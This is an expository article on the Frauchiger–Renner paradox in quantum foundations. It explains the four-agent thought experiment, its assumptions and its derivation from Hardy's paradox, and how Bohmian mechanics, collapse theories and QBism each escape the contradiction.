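# The Frauchiger–Renner paradox

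## The experiment and how the contradiction arises

The Frauchiger–Renner paradox is a thought experiment in the foundations of quantum mechanics, the theory that physicists use to describe atoms and light, and that many of them believe also describes everything made of these. Four agents take part, and each uses quantum theory to work out what the others have seen or are about to see. Given three assumptions that most people would readily accept, one of the agents becomes certain of a measurement result and then observes the opposite. Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner of ETH Zurich used the thought experiment in *Quantum theory cannot consistently describe the use of itself* (2018) to prove that the three assumptions cannot all be true. Their argument extends an older thought experiment, Wigner's friend, and requires only a little quantum theory.

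### The physics behind it

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a state that is a weighted sum of distinct alternatives. Spin is the usual example. A detector set along the vertical axis finds the spin of a silver atom either up or down, and physicists write the two corresponding states as |up⟩ and |down⟩. The atom can also be in the state

(|down⟩ + |up⟩)/√2.

The weights in such a sum are called amplitudes, and here each is 1/√2. By the Born rule, the probability of an outcome is the square of the size of its amplitude, so a vertical detector will register this atom as down half the time and up half the time.

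Unlike the probabilities in ordinary uncertainty, the amplitudes in a superposition can be negative. The minus state, (|down⟩ − |up⟩)/√2, gives the same even odds on a vertical detector as the plus state, but a horizontal detector always distinguishes the two. To find the amplitude for a horizontal outcome, one multiplies the amplitudes of matching terms and adds the results. Testing the plus state for the minus state gives 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so that outcome never occurs. Most of the paradox depends on sums like this one that equal zero.

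Textbooks give two rules for how a quantum state changes. An isolated system evolves unitarily, a deterministic and reversible process that preserves superpositions. When somebody measures the system, the superposition collapses to one of its alternatives, with the probability given by the Born rule. Schmid, Yīng and Leifer (2023) explain in *A review and analysis of six extended Wigner's friend arguments* that the textbook postulates do not define "measurement". A measuring device is made of atoms like everything else, so the first rule ought to cover it too. Physicists call this the measurement problem.

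### Wigner's friend

In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner put a person in the place of the device. Suppose Bob, the friend, sits in a sealed laboratory and measures the vertical spin of an atom in the state (|down⟩ + |up⟩)/√2. He sees, say, up, and from then on he takes the atom to be in the state |up⟩. Wigner stands outside. To him the laboratory is one large isolated system, Bob included, and unitary evolution brings it to the state

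(|down, Bob has recorded "down"⟩ + |up, Bob has recorded "up"⟩)/√2.

Eugene Wigner found this description of a conscious being absurd and concluded that quantum mechanics must have limits.

Two people now assign different states to the same atom. Whether they contradict each other depends on how one interprets a state. On the orthodox reading, a system has a definite property only if its state gives that property a definite value. Bob's state gives the spin a definite value and Wigner's does not, so one of them is wrong. Schmid and colleagues point out that most other interpretations drop this link between states and properties and so avoid the contradiction. Frauchiger and Renner similarly attribute the different states to a difference in knowledge, since Bob has seen the outcome and Wigner has not.

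But Wigner's ignorance cannot fully explain why he describes the laboratory by a superposition. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, credit this point to David Deutsch, who reworked the thought experiment in 1985. In Deutsch's version, Bob can send out a note to report that he has seen one definite outcome, without revealing which. The note would be the same for either outcome, so it leaves the superposition undisturbed. Wigner can then know that Bob has a result and still describe the laboratory by a superposition.

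That description can also be tested, in principle. Walleghem's doctoral thesis, *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), describes a test in which Wigner exactly reverses the evolution that occurred during Bob's measurement, then checks whether the atom and the laboratory are back in their starting state. If the superposition was the right description, the check succeeds every time. If the state had collapsed inside the laboratory, the reversal would leave the atom either up or down, and the check would fail in half of the runs. Wigner's superposition therefore gives a different prediction from a collapsed state whose outcome he doesn't know.

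Wigner and Bob still do not disagree about what Bob saw. In any given run, Wigner can either ask Bob for his result, and they will agree, or reverse the measurement, which erases the record. There may still be a fact about Bob's outcome that is hidden from Wigner. A contradiction about an outcome requires more agents.

### The protocol

Frauchiger and Renner's experiment has two friends, Alice and Bob, each in a sealed laboratory, and two superobservers, Ursula and Wigner, who can measure or reverse a whole laboratory with the friend inside it. Frauchiger and Renner made the spin Bob receives depend on a coin toss that someone else has seen, so that some information about his result could reach the outside without anyone opening his laboratory. All four participants know the procedure in advance. One round runs as follows.

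1. Alice measures a quantum system that serves as a coin. It gives heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. For heads she prepares a spin in the state |down⟩, and for tails in the state (|down⟩ + |up⟩)/√2. She sends the spin to Bob.
2. Bob measures the spin along the vertical axis and records down or up.
3. Ursula measures Alice's entire laboratory and announces her outcome, ok or fail.
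4. Wigner measures Bob's entire laboratory, which now contains the spin, and announces ok or fail.
5. If both superobservers got ok, the experiment stops. Otherwise the agents start another round.

Nobody can perform this experiment with people. Frauchiger and Renner compare it to the thought experiment of an observer who falls into a black hole, which tests whether a theory is coherent without anyone having to carry it out. They suggest that quantum computers could one day replace Alice and Bob, since a quantum computer has to keep its workings isolated from its surroundings anyway.

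Seen from outside, the coin begins in the state √(1/3)|heads⟩ + √(2/3)|tails⟩. Alice's preparation attaches |down⟩ to the first term and (|down⟩ + |up⟩)/√2 to the second. Multiplying out, and letting Bob's measurement copy the spin into his records, gives the joint state of the two laboratories:

(|heads, down⟩ + |tails, down⟩ + |tails, up⟩)/√3.

"Heads" here stands for Alice's whole laboratory with heads written in her notes and her memory, and "down" for Bob's whole laboratory with down in his. The superobservers do not ask the friends what they saw. Each tests for a particular superposition of the two possible records:

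Ursula's ok = (|heads⟩ − |tails⟩)/√2, and her fail = (|heads⟩ + |tails⟩)/√2;

Wigner's ok = (|down⟩ − |up⟩)/√2, and his fail = (|down⟩ + |up⟩)/√2.

This is the same kind of measurement the horizontal detector makes, but performed on a whole room. It amounts to undoing the friend's measurement and then measuring the original particle along a different axis.

Three combinations of outcomes have amplitude zero in the joint state.

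- Ursula gets ok and Bob has down. The terms with down are |heads, down⟩ and |tails, down⟩, with equal amplitudes. Ursula's ok has a plus sign on heads and a minus sign on tails, so the two contributions cancel: (1 − 1)/√6 = 0.
- Alice has heads and Bob has up. The joint state contains no such term.
- Alice has tails and Wigner gets ok. The terms with tails are |tails, down⟩ and |tails, up⟩, and against Wigner's ok they cancel in the same way.

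The combination in which both superobservers get ok survives. Written out, it is the state (|heads, down⟩ − |heads, up⟩ − |tails, down⟩ + |tails, up⟩)/2. Matching it term by term with the joint state gives

(1 − 0 − 1 + 1)/(2√3) = 1/(2√3),

and the square of this is 1/12.

On average, then, one round in twelve ends with two oks. *On the objectivity of measurement outcomes* (2021) treats the repetition of rounds as a needless complication, and one can follow the argument by considering only a round in which both oks occur. But in the original proof, the repetition keeps every probability other than 1 out of the agents' reasoning. Each round has probability p = 1/12 of ending the experiment, so the probability that some round ends it is p + p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² + …, which equals 1. Wigner can therefore be certain in advance that a round with two oks will come.

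### Three rules of inference

Frauchiger and Renner suggest thinking of the agents as computers that carry out the protocol and draw conclusions using the three assumptions as fixed rules.

Assumption Q covers the use of quantum theory. Suppose an agent has established that a system is in a state ψ at some time, and knows that a given measurement on the system will yield a value x by time t. If the Born rule gives probability 1 to x having the particular value ξ, the agent may conclude, "I am certain that x = ξ at time t." Q applies only when the probability is 1, so it does not depend on how probabilities below 1 are interpreted. It is a strong assumption because the system may be of any size and may contain other agents. Q does not require agents to be able to describe themselves as quantum systems. That requirement would have ruled out the Copenhagen view from the start, because on that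 view the observer must be distinct from the observed system.

Assumption C lets agents adopt one another's conclusions. If one agent is certain that a second agent, who reasons with the same theory, is certain that x = ξ at time t, then the first agent may also be certain that x = ξ at time t.

Under Assumption S, which concerns single outcomes, an agent who has established "I am certain that x = ξ at time t" must deny "I am certain that x ≠ ξ at time t." Frauchiger and Renner list this assumption separately because the mathematics of quantum theory does not contain it, even though it looks like pure logic.

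### The chain

Consider a round in which Ursula and Wigner both get ok, and begin with Alice.

Suppose Alice has seen tails. She knows that she sent Bob a spin in the state (|down⟩ + |up⟩)/√2, and that his measurement will leave his laboratory in the matching superposition of records. That superposition is Wigner's fail state, so fail has probability 1, and by Q Alice is certain that Wigner will get fail.

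Suppose Bob has seen up. If the coin had shown heads, Alice would have sent him |down⟩, and by Q he would have been certain to see down. So the coin showed tails, and Bob is certain that Alice knows it. He can also repeat her calculation, so he is certain that she is certain that Wigner will get fail. This is only a conclusion about what Alice is certain of, but C lets him be certain himself that Wigner will get fail.

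In this round, Ursula gets ok. That result never occurs when Bob sees down, so by Q she is certain that he saw up. She knows that Bob, having seen up, is certain that Wigner will get fail, so by C she is certain of it too.

Wigner hears Ursula announce her ok before he makes his own measurement. He retraces her reasoning and, with a third use of C, is certain that he is about to get fail. The whole chain fits on a line:

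Ursula gets ok ⇒ Bob saw up ⇒ Alice saw tails ⇒ Wigner will get fail.

Wigner then measures Bob's laboratory and gets ok. He was certain from the outset, by Q, that such a round would occur, and in it he is committed to both ok and fail as the result of the same measurement. Only this last step uses S, under which he cannot hold both, and this completes the contradiction.

Each link in the chain looks sound on its own. Frauchiger and Renner note that one could halt the experiment just after Bob's inference and compare his notes with Alice's. Whenever he had written that she was certain of fail, her notes would confirm it. But the chain as a whole conflicts with a direct calculation from the joint state, which gives Ursula ok in one round out of six and both superobservers ok in one out of twelve. Wigner therefore gets ok in half of the rounds in which Ursula does, although the chain implies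 that he never gets ok in those rounds.

From this, Frauchiger and Renner derive the theorem that any theory satisfying Q, C and S gives contradictory statements about the experiment. They also present the contradiction as a bet. A gambler plays Wigner's part, and a casino supplies the other three agents. The casino owes the gambler €1,000 if Alice's coin showed heads, and the gambler owes the casino €500 if it showed tails. When both superobservers get ok, the gambler argues that tails would have guaranteed fail for Wigner, so the coin showed heads. The casino replies that Ursula's ok means Bob saw up, which heads would have prevented, so the coin showed tails. Both arguments use only the zero amplitudes listed above, and Frauchiger and Renner leave it to others to decide how a judge should rule.

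### The debt to Hardy's paradox

Frauchiger and Renner acknowledge that their choice of state and measurements comes from a result that the physicist Lucien Hardy published in the early 1990s. *Epistemic Horizons* (2020) describes their argument as a "Wigner's Friendification" of Hardy's paradox. Hardy's setting has two distant parties and no sealed laboratories. The parties share a pair of particles in an entangled state, which is a joint state that cannot be split into a separate state for each particle. Each party chooses one of two measurements to make on their own particle. In the present experiment's labels, the first party chooses between Alice's measurement and Ursula's, and the second between Bob's and Wigner's. The Born rule gives these probabilities for each pair of choices.

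| Measurements | Possible outcome pairs | Impossible pair |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's and Bob's | heads, down (1/3); tails, down (1/3); tails, up (1/3) | heads, up |
| Alice's and Wigner's | heads, ok (1/6); heads, fail (1/6); tails, fail (2/3) | tails, ok |
| Ursula's and Bob's | ok, up (1/6); fail, down (2/3); fail, up (1/6) | ok, down |
| Ursula's and Wigner's | ok, ok (1/12); ok, fail (1/12); fail, ok (1/12); fail, fail (3/4) | none |

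Suppose that each particle carried a predetermined answer to each of the two measurements it might undergo, and that its answers did not depend on what the distant party chose. In a run that gives ok and ok, the third row implies that the answer to Bob's measurement is up. The first row then implies that the answer to Alice's is tails, and the second implies that the answer to Wigner's is fail. But Wigner's result was ok, so the particles cannot carry such answers. Walleghem, Soares Barbosa and colleagues (2024), in *A refined Frauchiger–Renner paradox based on strong contextuality*, emphasise that the argument needs no statistics. It requires only knowing which pairs of outcomes are possible, and its steps match the four agents' reasoning.

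In any one run of Hardy's version, each party makes only one of the two measurements, so one can easily avoid the contradiction by saying that a measurement nobody made has no result. Frauchiger and Renner rule out this response by having all four measurements take place. In each laboratory, the friend makes one measurement, and the superobserver then undoes it and makes the other. Their agents never choose between measurements, and no step of the argument refers to what would have happened had somebody chosen otherwise. A critic can still raise a narrower objection. Schmid and colleagues observe that arguments of this family all rely on assumptions about how outcomes are correlated when no observer could ever collect them together. Alice's outcome of tails and Wigner's result are such a pair once Ursula has measured Alice's laboratory.

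### From single worlds to a neutral theorem

The result first appeared, with a bolder message, in the online preprint *Single-world interpretations of quantum theory cannot be self-consistent* (Frauchiger and Renner, 2016). Frauchiger and Renner worked with three similar properties: compliance with quantum theory, a single outcome for each measurement, and self-consistency. They first noted that "up occurred" is not the logical negation of "down occurred", so a theory in which both occur is at least coherent. They considered self-consistency essential to any reasonable theory, so they concluded that either future experiments would show quantum theory to be inaccurate for some systems, or physicists would have to give up the idea of a single world.

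*Wigner and his many friends* (2019) says that the version published in 2018 moderates that claim. The thought experiment is the same, but consistency between agents is now assumption C, which can be denied just as the other two can. The published theorem shows that at least one of Q, C and S is false but does not determine which, and the schools of interpretation disagree about which one to give up.

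## Does quantum theory apply to laboratories with agents in them? The Bohmian and collapse answers

Assumption Q lets Alice treat Bob's laboratory as she would an atom. She cannot do this in collapse theories, because unitary evolution breaks down somewhere between the scale of an atom and that of a laboratory. As a result, the superpositions that Ursula and Wigner test for are gone before they measure. Bohmian mechanics keeps unitary evolution at every scale, but the state that Alice assigns to Bob's spin omits part of a wave that later affects Wigner's result. In both kinds of theory, each measurement has one outcome and agents who reason correctly never disagree, so Frauchiger and Renner list both as violating Q.

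### Particles and a guiding wave

Louis de Broglie proposed an early form of Bohmian mechanics in 1927, and David Bohm published a full version in 1952. In this theory, matter consists of particles that have definite positions at all times. The quantum state, which Bohmians usually call the wave function, never collapses. It determines how the particles move through a further law, the guiding equation. Fundamentally, there is only one wave function, that of the whole universe. Tausk (2019), in *A Brief Introduction to the Foundations of Quantum Theory*, notes that the theory's statistics match those of textbook quantum mechanics exactly.

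After Bob's measurement, the wave function has one part in which his records read "down" and another in which they read "up". The particles that make up Bob, his notes and his apparatus are in an arrangement that belongs to only one of these parts, so Bob has seen one result. The other part remains, and Bohmians call it an empty wave because it has no particles to guide. It could affect the particles only if it overlapped with the occupied part again. This never happens in ordinary life, so one can normally ignore the empty wave, but Ursula's measurement makes the two parts overlap.

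Take a round in which Alice has seen tails. She describes Bob's spin by (|down⟩ + |up⟩)/√2 and ignores the wave for heads. If there were no such wave, her prediction would be right, because Ursula's measurement would leave Bob's laboratory in Wigner's fail state. But the joint state also contains |heads, down⟩. When Ursula gets ok, the heads and tails contributions to Bob's down cancel, and only the up term remains:

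−(1/√6) |Ursula's ok, up⟩.

Bob's laboratory is now in the state |up⟩, which gives Wigner ok half the time. Alice was certain of fail because she assumed a superposition of down and up, but the empty wave for heads has removed the down part. Lazarovici and Hubert (2019), in *How Quantum Mechanics can consistently describe the use of itself*, do this calculation for every step of the protocol. They find that whenever a round ends with two oks, Alice had seen tails and Bob had seen up.

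If Wigner measures first and gets ok, the two tails terms cancel, leaving (1/√6)|heads, Wigner's ok⟩. Alice's laboratory is then in the state |heads⟩, and Ursula gets ok half the time. The probability of two oks is still 1/12, but now Alice saw heads and Bob saw down whenever both occur. Alice's rule that tails guarantees fail for Wigner is now correct, but Ursula can no longer infer from her ok that Bob saw up.

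Frauchiger and Renner call this a clear departure from standard quantum mechanics, in which the order of measurements on separate systems is irrelevant. Lazarovici and Hubert reply that the standard theory guarantees only that the joint probabilities of the superobservers' outcomes do not depend on the order, and that Bohmian mechanics respects this. The guarantee does not cover what happened inside the laboratories.

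They acknowledge that, on this reply, Ursula's measurement of Alice's laboratory influences the result Wigner gets from Bob's, however far apart the two laboratories are. Nobody could use this influence to send a signal faster than light. Wigner would notice it only if he had a record of the coin toss. Ursula would have to include that record in her own measurement, since it would otherwise prevent the heads and tails waves from overlapping, and she cannot reach it faster than light. The difficulty with relativity is that a Bohmian needs one of the two measurements to come first. If no light signal can pass between them, observers in relative motion disagree about the order, and relativity treats their accounts as equally good. In the published protocol Wigner waits for Ursula's announcement, which fixes the order, but the calculation would be the same if he didn't wait.

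Lazarovici and Hubert argue that every theory with single outcomes and no collapse faces this conflict. They would give up the strong principle that all frames of reference are equally valid for evaluating a theory's predictions, and they point to versions of Bohmian mechanics that still agree with relativity in everything observable. They think Frauchiger and Renner should have made this conflict the point of the thought experiment.

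### Does Bohmian mechanics violate Q?

Lazarovici and Hubert do not accept that Bohmian mechanics violates Q. They hold that a complete description of the experiment is consistent and that Q, C and S are all true when properly applied, so the theorem as stated is incorrect. In their view, Q tacitly allows an outside observer to assume that measurements inside a laboratory have not collapsed the quantum state. Ursula relies on this assumption when she infers from her "ok" result that Bob saw up. Alice, however, discards the heads part of the state as soon as she sees tails. They therefore attribute the contradiction to Alice starting from the wrong quantum state, not to a faulty rule of inference.

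The disagreement depends on what it takes to establish a system's state, which an agent must do before using Q. In textbook quantum mechanics, preparing a spin is enough. Lazarovici and Hubert require Alice to consider the wave function of everything that will later interact with the spin's surroundings, including Ursula's apparatus. She can do this because all four agents know the protocol. But Lazarovici and Hubert also grant that the spin has its own effective state when Bob measures it, and that after tails this is the state Alice prepared. That is enough for Q, as Frauchiger and Renner worded it, to yield "Wigner will get fail". It seems fairer to say that Bohmian mechanics restricts Q than that it leaves Q intact, though the contradiction disappears either way.

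The restriction matters to anyone who would rather not start from the wave function of the universe. Bohmians have warned that postulating their laws separately for subsystems would "risk inconsistency", and Frauchiger and Renner reply that this inconsistency arises in their experiment. If each agent applied the Bohmian equations directly to the systems around them, they would reason as Q prescribes and each measurement would still have one outcome, so C would fail. Lazarovici and Hubert answer that the same caution applies to any fundamental theory. An astronomer who treats a sun and its nearest planet as an isolated pair must first check that other masses are too far away to matter, and Alice has neglected a comparable check.

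### Collapse inside the laboratory

Collapse theories change the equations. Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published the best-known one, usually called GRW, in 1986. In GRW, a particle's wave function contracts to a small region at random moments, without any measurement. For a single particle this happens about once in tens of millions of years, by Tausk's figures, so experiments on atoms are practically unaffected. The rate grows with the number of particles, and in an object of 10²⁴ particles a collapse occurs about every nanosecond. In a superposition of two written records, the ink particles are in different places for heads and tails. Once the wave function of one particle contracts to its place in the heads record, the tails record is gone.

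Suppose, then, that both friends' measurements collapse the state. With probability 1/3 Alice sees heads, and Bob sees down. With probability 2/3 she sees tails, and Bob's measurement collapses the spin to down or up with equal chances. The three possible pairs of records (heads and down, tails and down, tails and up) therefore have probability 1/3 each. Ursula's ok has amplitude 1/√2 on heads and −1/√2 on tails. With only one of the two present, nothing can cancel, and she gets ok with probability 1/2 in either case. The same holds for Wigner, independently of her, so the probability of two oks is

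(1/3 × 1/4) + (1/3 × 1/4) + (1/3 × 1/4) = 1/4.

The experiment now ends after four rounds on average instead of twelve. The three terms are equal, so the three pairs of records are still equally likely after two oks. The only inference by the agents that still holds is Bob's, that up means tails. Ursula can no longer conclude anything about Bob from her ok, and Alice can no longer conclude anything about Wigner from tails.

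The probability that both superobservers get ok changes from 1/12 only if both laboratories collapse. If only Alice's does, tails still guarantees fail for Wigner, and heads contributes 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. If only Bob's does, down guarantees fail for Ursula, and up contributes 1/12. Detecting a collapse in just one laboratory would therefore require counting each superobserver's oks separately. Ursula, for instance, gets ok in half of all rounds if Alice's laboratory has collapsed and in a sixth of them if neither has.

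A collapse theorist can attribute the whole paradox to vagueness about when collapse occurs, as Muciño and Okon (2020) do in *Wigner's convoluted friends*. They claim that the proof needs a fourth assumption, H, which says that a measurement inside a closed laboratory causes a collapse for those inside but not for those outside. Alice uses the first half of H and Ursula the second. H is false in GRW, Bohmian mechanics and any other theory that is unambiguous about collapse, and Muciño and Okon conclude that the theorem does not really affect these theories. Tausk agrees, writing that if a spontaneous collapse destroys the superposition in Alice's laboratory, both she and Ursula have to take it into account.

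This diagnosis is convincing. Muciño and Okon's further argument, that such an elaborate experiment was unnecessary, is less convincing. In their version, Wigner and a friend share a pair of particles whose vertical spins are always opposite, and the friend measures one of them. If she finds up, she is certain that Wigner will find down on the other. By H, Wigner still gives up and down even odds, so by C, they say, she must do so too. But C, as Frauchiger and Renner define it, lets an agent adopt only what another agent is certain of, and Wigner is not certain of either result. Nor does anyone in this version observe a result that they were certain would not occur. Tausk also offers a shorter paradox, in which a friend predicts the result of a measurement on his own laboratory, himself included. Q does not require agents to describe themselves in this way. Frauchiger and Renner need a second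 laboratory partly so that Alice can make a prediction about a measurement on Bob instead of on herself.

Some physicists deny Q without proposing a law of collapse. One approach that Frauchiger and Renner mention, the CSM ontology, postulates that the measuring devices around a quantum system cannot themselves be treated as a quantum system. *Wigner's Friend Paradox Revisited* (2026) proposes a modified Copenhagen interpretation in which measurements collapse one universal, observer-independent state even inside isolated laboratories. Like GRW, this implies a probability of 1/4. But the paper does not specify what counts as a measurement, whereas GRW gives a rate of collapse for any system.

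### Settling the casino bet

Frauchiger and Renner left others to judge their bet, in which the casino pays the gambler €1,000 on heads and the gambler pays the casino €500 on tails. The bet is fair before the round begins, since 1/3 × €1,000 − 2/3 × €500 = 0. The dispute arises after both measurements give "ok", and the calculations above are enough to settle it.

| Theory | Probability of two oks | What the friends saw, given two oks | Who pays |
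|---|---|---|---|
| Bohmian, Ursula measures first | 1/12 | tails, up | gambler pays €500 |
| Bohmian, Wigner measures first | 1/12 | heads, down | casino pays €1,000 |
| Collapse in both laboratories | 1/4 | heads, down; tails, down; or tails, up (1/3 each) | undecided: heads 1/3, tails 2/3 |

Under the published protocol, a Bohmian judge rules for the casino. The gambler argues that Wigner's outcome "ok" rules out tails, but this inference fails because of the empty wave. If the superobservers measured so far apart that the order of their measurements depended on the frame of reference, the judge would need to know which frame is the right one, and she could not determine that by any experiment.

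A judge who believes in collapse rejects both arguments. The coin did land either heads or tails, but two oks are no evidence of which, and the gambler's expected gain is still zero. Opening Alice's laboratory afterwards would not reveal how the coin landed, because Ursula's ok leaves the laboratory in an equal superposition of heads and tails, which immediately collapses to one or the other with equal probability, whatever Alice originally saw. Asking both friends for their results before the superobservers measured would have changed nothing in a collapse theory, but it would have changed the experiment in Bohmian mechanics, because any trace of the results outside the laboratories, even in the positions of air molecules, stops the waves from interfering. Lazarovici and Hubert point out that Ursula's inference then fails but Alice's does not. With traces of both results outside the laboratories,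 the Bohmian figures become those in the bottom row.

### Could anyone run the experiment?

A few dozen rounds would be enough to tell 1/12 from 1/4, but the superobservers' measurement is hard to carry out. Testing a laboratory for ok means bringing two macroscopically different waves back together, which requires precise control of every particle involved. Lazarovici and Hubert compare this to a violation of the second law of thermodynamics. A result of 1/4 would also be hard to interpret, because a leak of information from both laboratories produces the same number as a real collapse. Results that matched the uncollapsed state throughout would be more informative. They would rule out collapse for friends of the kind used, but would not distinguish Bohmian mechanics from other theories without collapse.

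The proposal to replace Alice and Bob with quantum computers addresses the problem of control, and physicists have developed it furthest for a related result, the Local Friendliness theorem. The theorem assumes that every observed event is an absolute fact, and that a freely chosen action is uncorrelated with relevant events outside its future light cone, the region that light from it could reach. These assumptions limit how strongly the results of distant experimenters can be correlated when one of them may either ask a friend for a measurement's result or reverse that measurement. Quantum theory predicts correlations beyond this limit. Schmid and colleagues consider this the most compelling of the six arguments they review.

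In Bohmian mechanics, the predicted violation occurs and the assumption about free actions fails, because Ursula can influence Wigner's result. Collapse theories predict no violation if the friend's measurement causes a collapse. The value of the test therefore depends on what serves as the friend. The first experiment used a single photon, which few people would consider an observer.

Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022), in *A "thoughtful" Local Friendliness no-go theorem*, propose a friend whom more people would accept, a human-level AI running on a quantum computer, which they name QUALL-E. *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024) gives their estimate that this would require about 10¹⁹ logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer, and a sequence of 10¹⁴ operations. According to *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing*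 (2024), the experimenters would also have to be at least as far apart as the Earth and the Moon, but both the AI and the quantum computer are technically feasible within decades. Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, observe that AI has advanced remarkably since the proposal but that quantum computers lag far behind.

Laux and Cavalcanti have built much simpler friends and run them on an IBM quantum computer. One records a measurement outcome and switches a device on or off accordingly. Another uses a first outcome to guess a second, and a third friend uses the first outcome to decide how much to bet. All of them violated the Local Friendliness limit. But the experimenters had worked out the betting policy in advance and the circuit only carried it out, so these friends fall some way short of agents who reason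 with quantum theory. Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, doubts that even human-level ability would be enough. He suggests that the reasons Wiseman and colleagues give for treating the friend's thoughts as real apply only if the friend is conscious.

Collapse theorists have a more specific reason to worry about such a friend. In GRW, a superposition is short-lived only if many particles are in different places in its two alternatives, and in some other models the rate of collapse depends on how much mass is displaced. A person who sees heads instead of tails moves a lot of matter differently, if only in writing down the result. A quantum computer could store the same difference in the directions of electron spins, displacing hardly any mass. If each of 10¹⁹ logical qubits displaced even one particle far enough, Tausk's rate would imply about ten thousand collapses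 a second, and the superposition would last well under a second. If the qubits displaced nothing, the superposition could survive, and two oks would occur once in twelve rounds, as they do without collapse. Denying Q would then no longer explain the result. The quantum state in GRW is meant to contain all the facts, and here it would contain both heads and tails. A defender of the theory would have to say that this friend had not seen one definite result, however intelligently it reported on its measurement.

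## May one agent adopt another's conclusion? QBism and the logic of shared knowledge

Someone who accepts Q for every kind of friend can still block the argument by rejecting Assumption C, which lets Bob, Ursula and Wigner each adopt a certainty that began with Alice. People use C all the time. In a puzzle about muddy children, Ann and Ben both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks Ben whether he knows if his own forehead is muddy. Ben says no. Ann reasons that if her forehead were clean, Ben would have known that the mud was on his, so he must see mud on hers. Because she is certain that he is certain she is muddy, she becomes certain of it herself.

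Epistemic logic, the formal study of such reasoning, writes K_A φ for "Ann knows that φ". Her last step is then

K_A K_B φ ⇒ K_A φ.

In *Logic meets Wigner's Friend (and their Friends)*, Baltag and Smets (2023) call this rule knowledge transfer and derive it from two standard principles. The first, factivity, is that whatever Ben knows is true (K_B φ ⇒ φ). The second, monotonicity, is that anyone who knows a statement also knows whatever it logically implies. Since "Ben knows that φ" implies φ, Ann knows φ if she knows that Ben knows φ.

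C has the same form but concerns certainty, and people can be certain of things that are false. Factivity therefore doesn't justify C, which needs a separate justification. It has one in Ann and Ben's case, because Ben is looking at mud that is really there and nobody interferes with either of them before Ann finishes her reasoning.

### Trusting an agent whom someone will measure

Alice's position is different. When she sees tails, she becomes certain that Wigner will get the result "fail". But before Wigner makes his measurement, Ursula measures Alice's whole laboratory, which can erase Alice's record of the coin.

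The best-known objection to trusting Alice comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *It's hard to think when someone Hadamards your brain* (2018). A Hadamard is an operation in quantum computing that turns each of two definite states into an equal superposition. Aaronson accepts that Ursula's ok implies up, and that up implies tails, but not that tails implies fail for Wigner. That last inference is right if everybody leaves Alice alone, but he thinks it no longer holds once we know that Ursula is going to scramble her brain. More generally, he holds that a quantum prediction that looks certain may be conditional on somebody making a particular measurement. Two such predictions cannot be chained together if making one measurement destroys the situation that the other prediction was about.

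Frauchiger and Renner reply that, if the experiment stopped early, Alice's notes would confirm what Bob had written about her. They also reply that the information about the coin survives the loss of Alice's record. Even after Ursula's ok, one can recover Alice's value from Bob's, since a result of up means the coin landed tails. Baltag and Smets regard this second copy as part of the point of the experiment, since simpler versions of Wigner's friend depend on erasing the only record.

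Both replies support the claim that Alice saw tails and reasoned properly at the time, but they do not justify relying on her prediction, because Ursula's ok outcome removes the superposition on which Alice based it. Another agent can therefore correctly infer what Alice saw and still be wrong to adopt her conclusion.

Polychronakos (2024), in *Quantum mechanical rules for observed observers and the consistency of quantum theory*, turns the objection into explicit rules. He starts with a simpler case, in which Bob measures a spin prepared in an equal superposition and finds it up. Wigner then measures Bob, but not the spin, to test whether he is in a superposition of having seen up and having seen down. If Bob now measures the spin again, he finds it down half the time, although nobody has touched it in between. Polychronakos doubts that Wigner's measurement scrambles Bob's brain in any ordinary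 sense, because Bob is in a superposition of two clear-headed states throughout and so would notice nothing.

His amended Q lets an agent be certain of a result only if she knows that nobody will measure her in this way before the result comes in. His amended C requires the same of both the agent who adopts a conclusion and the agent she adopts it from. Under the amended Q, Alice cannot be certain of fail. The amended C prevents Bob from adopting her certainty, because Wigner is going to measure him.

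Del Rio and Renner (2024), in their *Reply to* Polychronakos, agree that these rules remove the contradiction but think they give up too much. They distinguish two restrictions. The first is that an agent should not trust a prediction that somebody made after a destructive measurement of their memory. They consider this sensible but irrelevant, since all the agents in the experiment finish reasoning before anyone measures them. They raise three objections to the second, which bars an agent from trusting a prediction because its author will be measured later.

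One problem is that the restriction is vague. It cannot cover only the superobservers' original measurements, because slightly rotated versions of them would also produce contradictions. But if it covers every later measurement, it also rules out ordinary reasoning, since all memories eventually interact with their surroundings.

Another objection uses a small experiment. Alice and Bob share two particles whose measurement results always match. Bob measures his particle and tells Alice what result she will get. She then measures hers and gets that result. Afterwards, Wigner measures Bob's laboratory. If this later measurement made Bob's prediction unreliable, Alice could sometimes tell from her result what Wigner was about to do, so Wigner could send signals into the past.

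The remaining objection is practical. In quantum cryptography, when Bob announces that he used a particular setting, Alice has to infer that he did use it, and it is unclear whether she could guarantee the secrecy of a key without C. She might manage without C by simulating Bob as a quantum system, but in a network the memory required grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The argument about signals does not quite apply to Polychronakos's rules as he words them, because they only exclude measurements made before the predicted result. But if Wigner measures Bob after Bob has sent his message and before Alice measures her particle, the amended C forbids Alice to rely on a message that is still correct. The rule is therefore stricter than Polychronakos's own argument for it, since he says that a prediction is reliable if it is passed on in time to somebody whom nobody will measure.

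### QBism

QBism, which developed out of a Bayesian approach to quantum theory, rejects C even if no agent's memory is damaged, because it treats the theory as a tool for deciding how to bet on one's own future experiences. In this view, a quantum state expresses an agent's expectations, and a measurement outcome is the experience of whoever makes the measurement. Even probability 1 expresses only the agent's complete confidence, and nothing in nature guarantees the result. Agents use the Born rule to check that their own beliefs are consistent with one another, and the rule does not require those beliefs to agree with anyone else's.

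Suppose Bob keeps a notebook. After seeing up, he may write "Alice is certain that Wigner will get fail", which is a bet on what she would tell him if he asked. Assumption C requires him to add "I am certain that Wigner will get fail". For a QBist, this second entry is a separate bet on a different experience, and Bob can decline to make it without contradicting the first.

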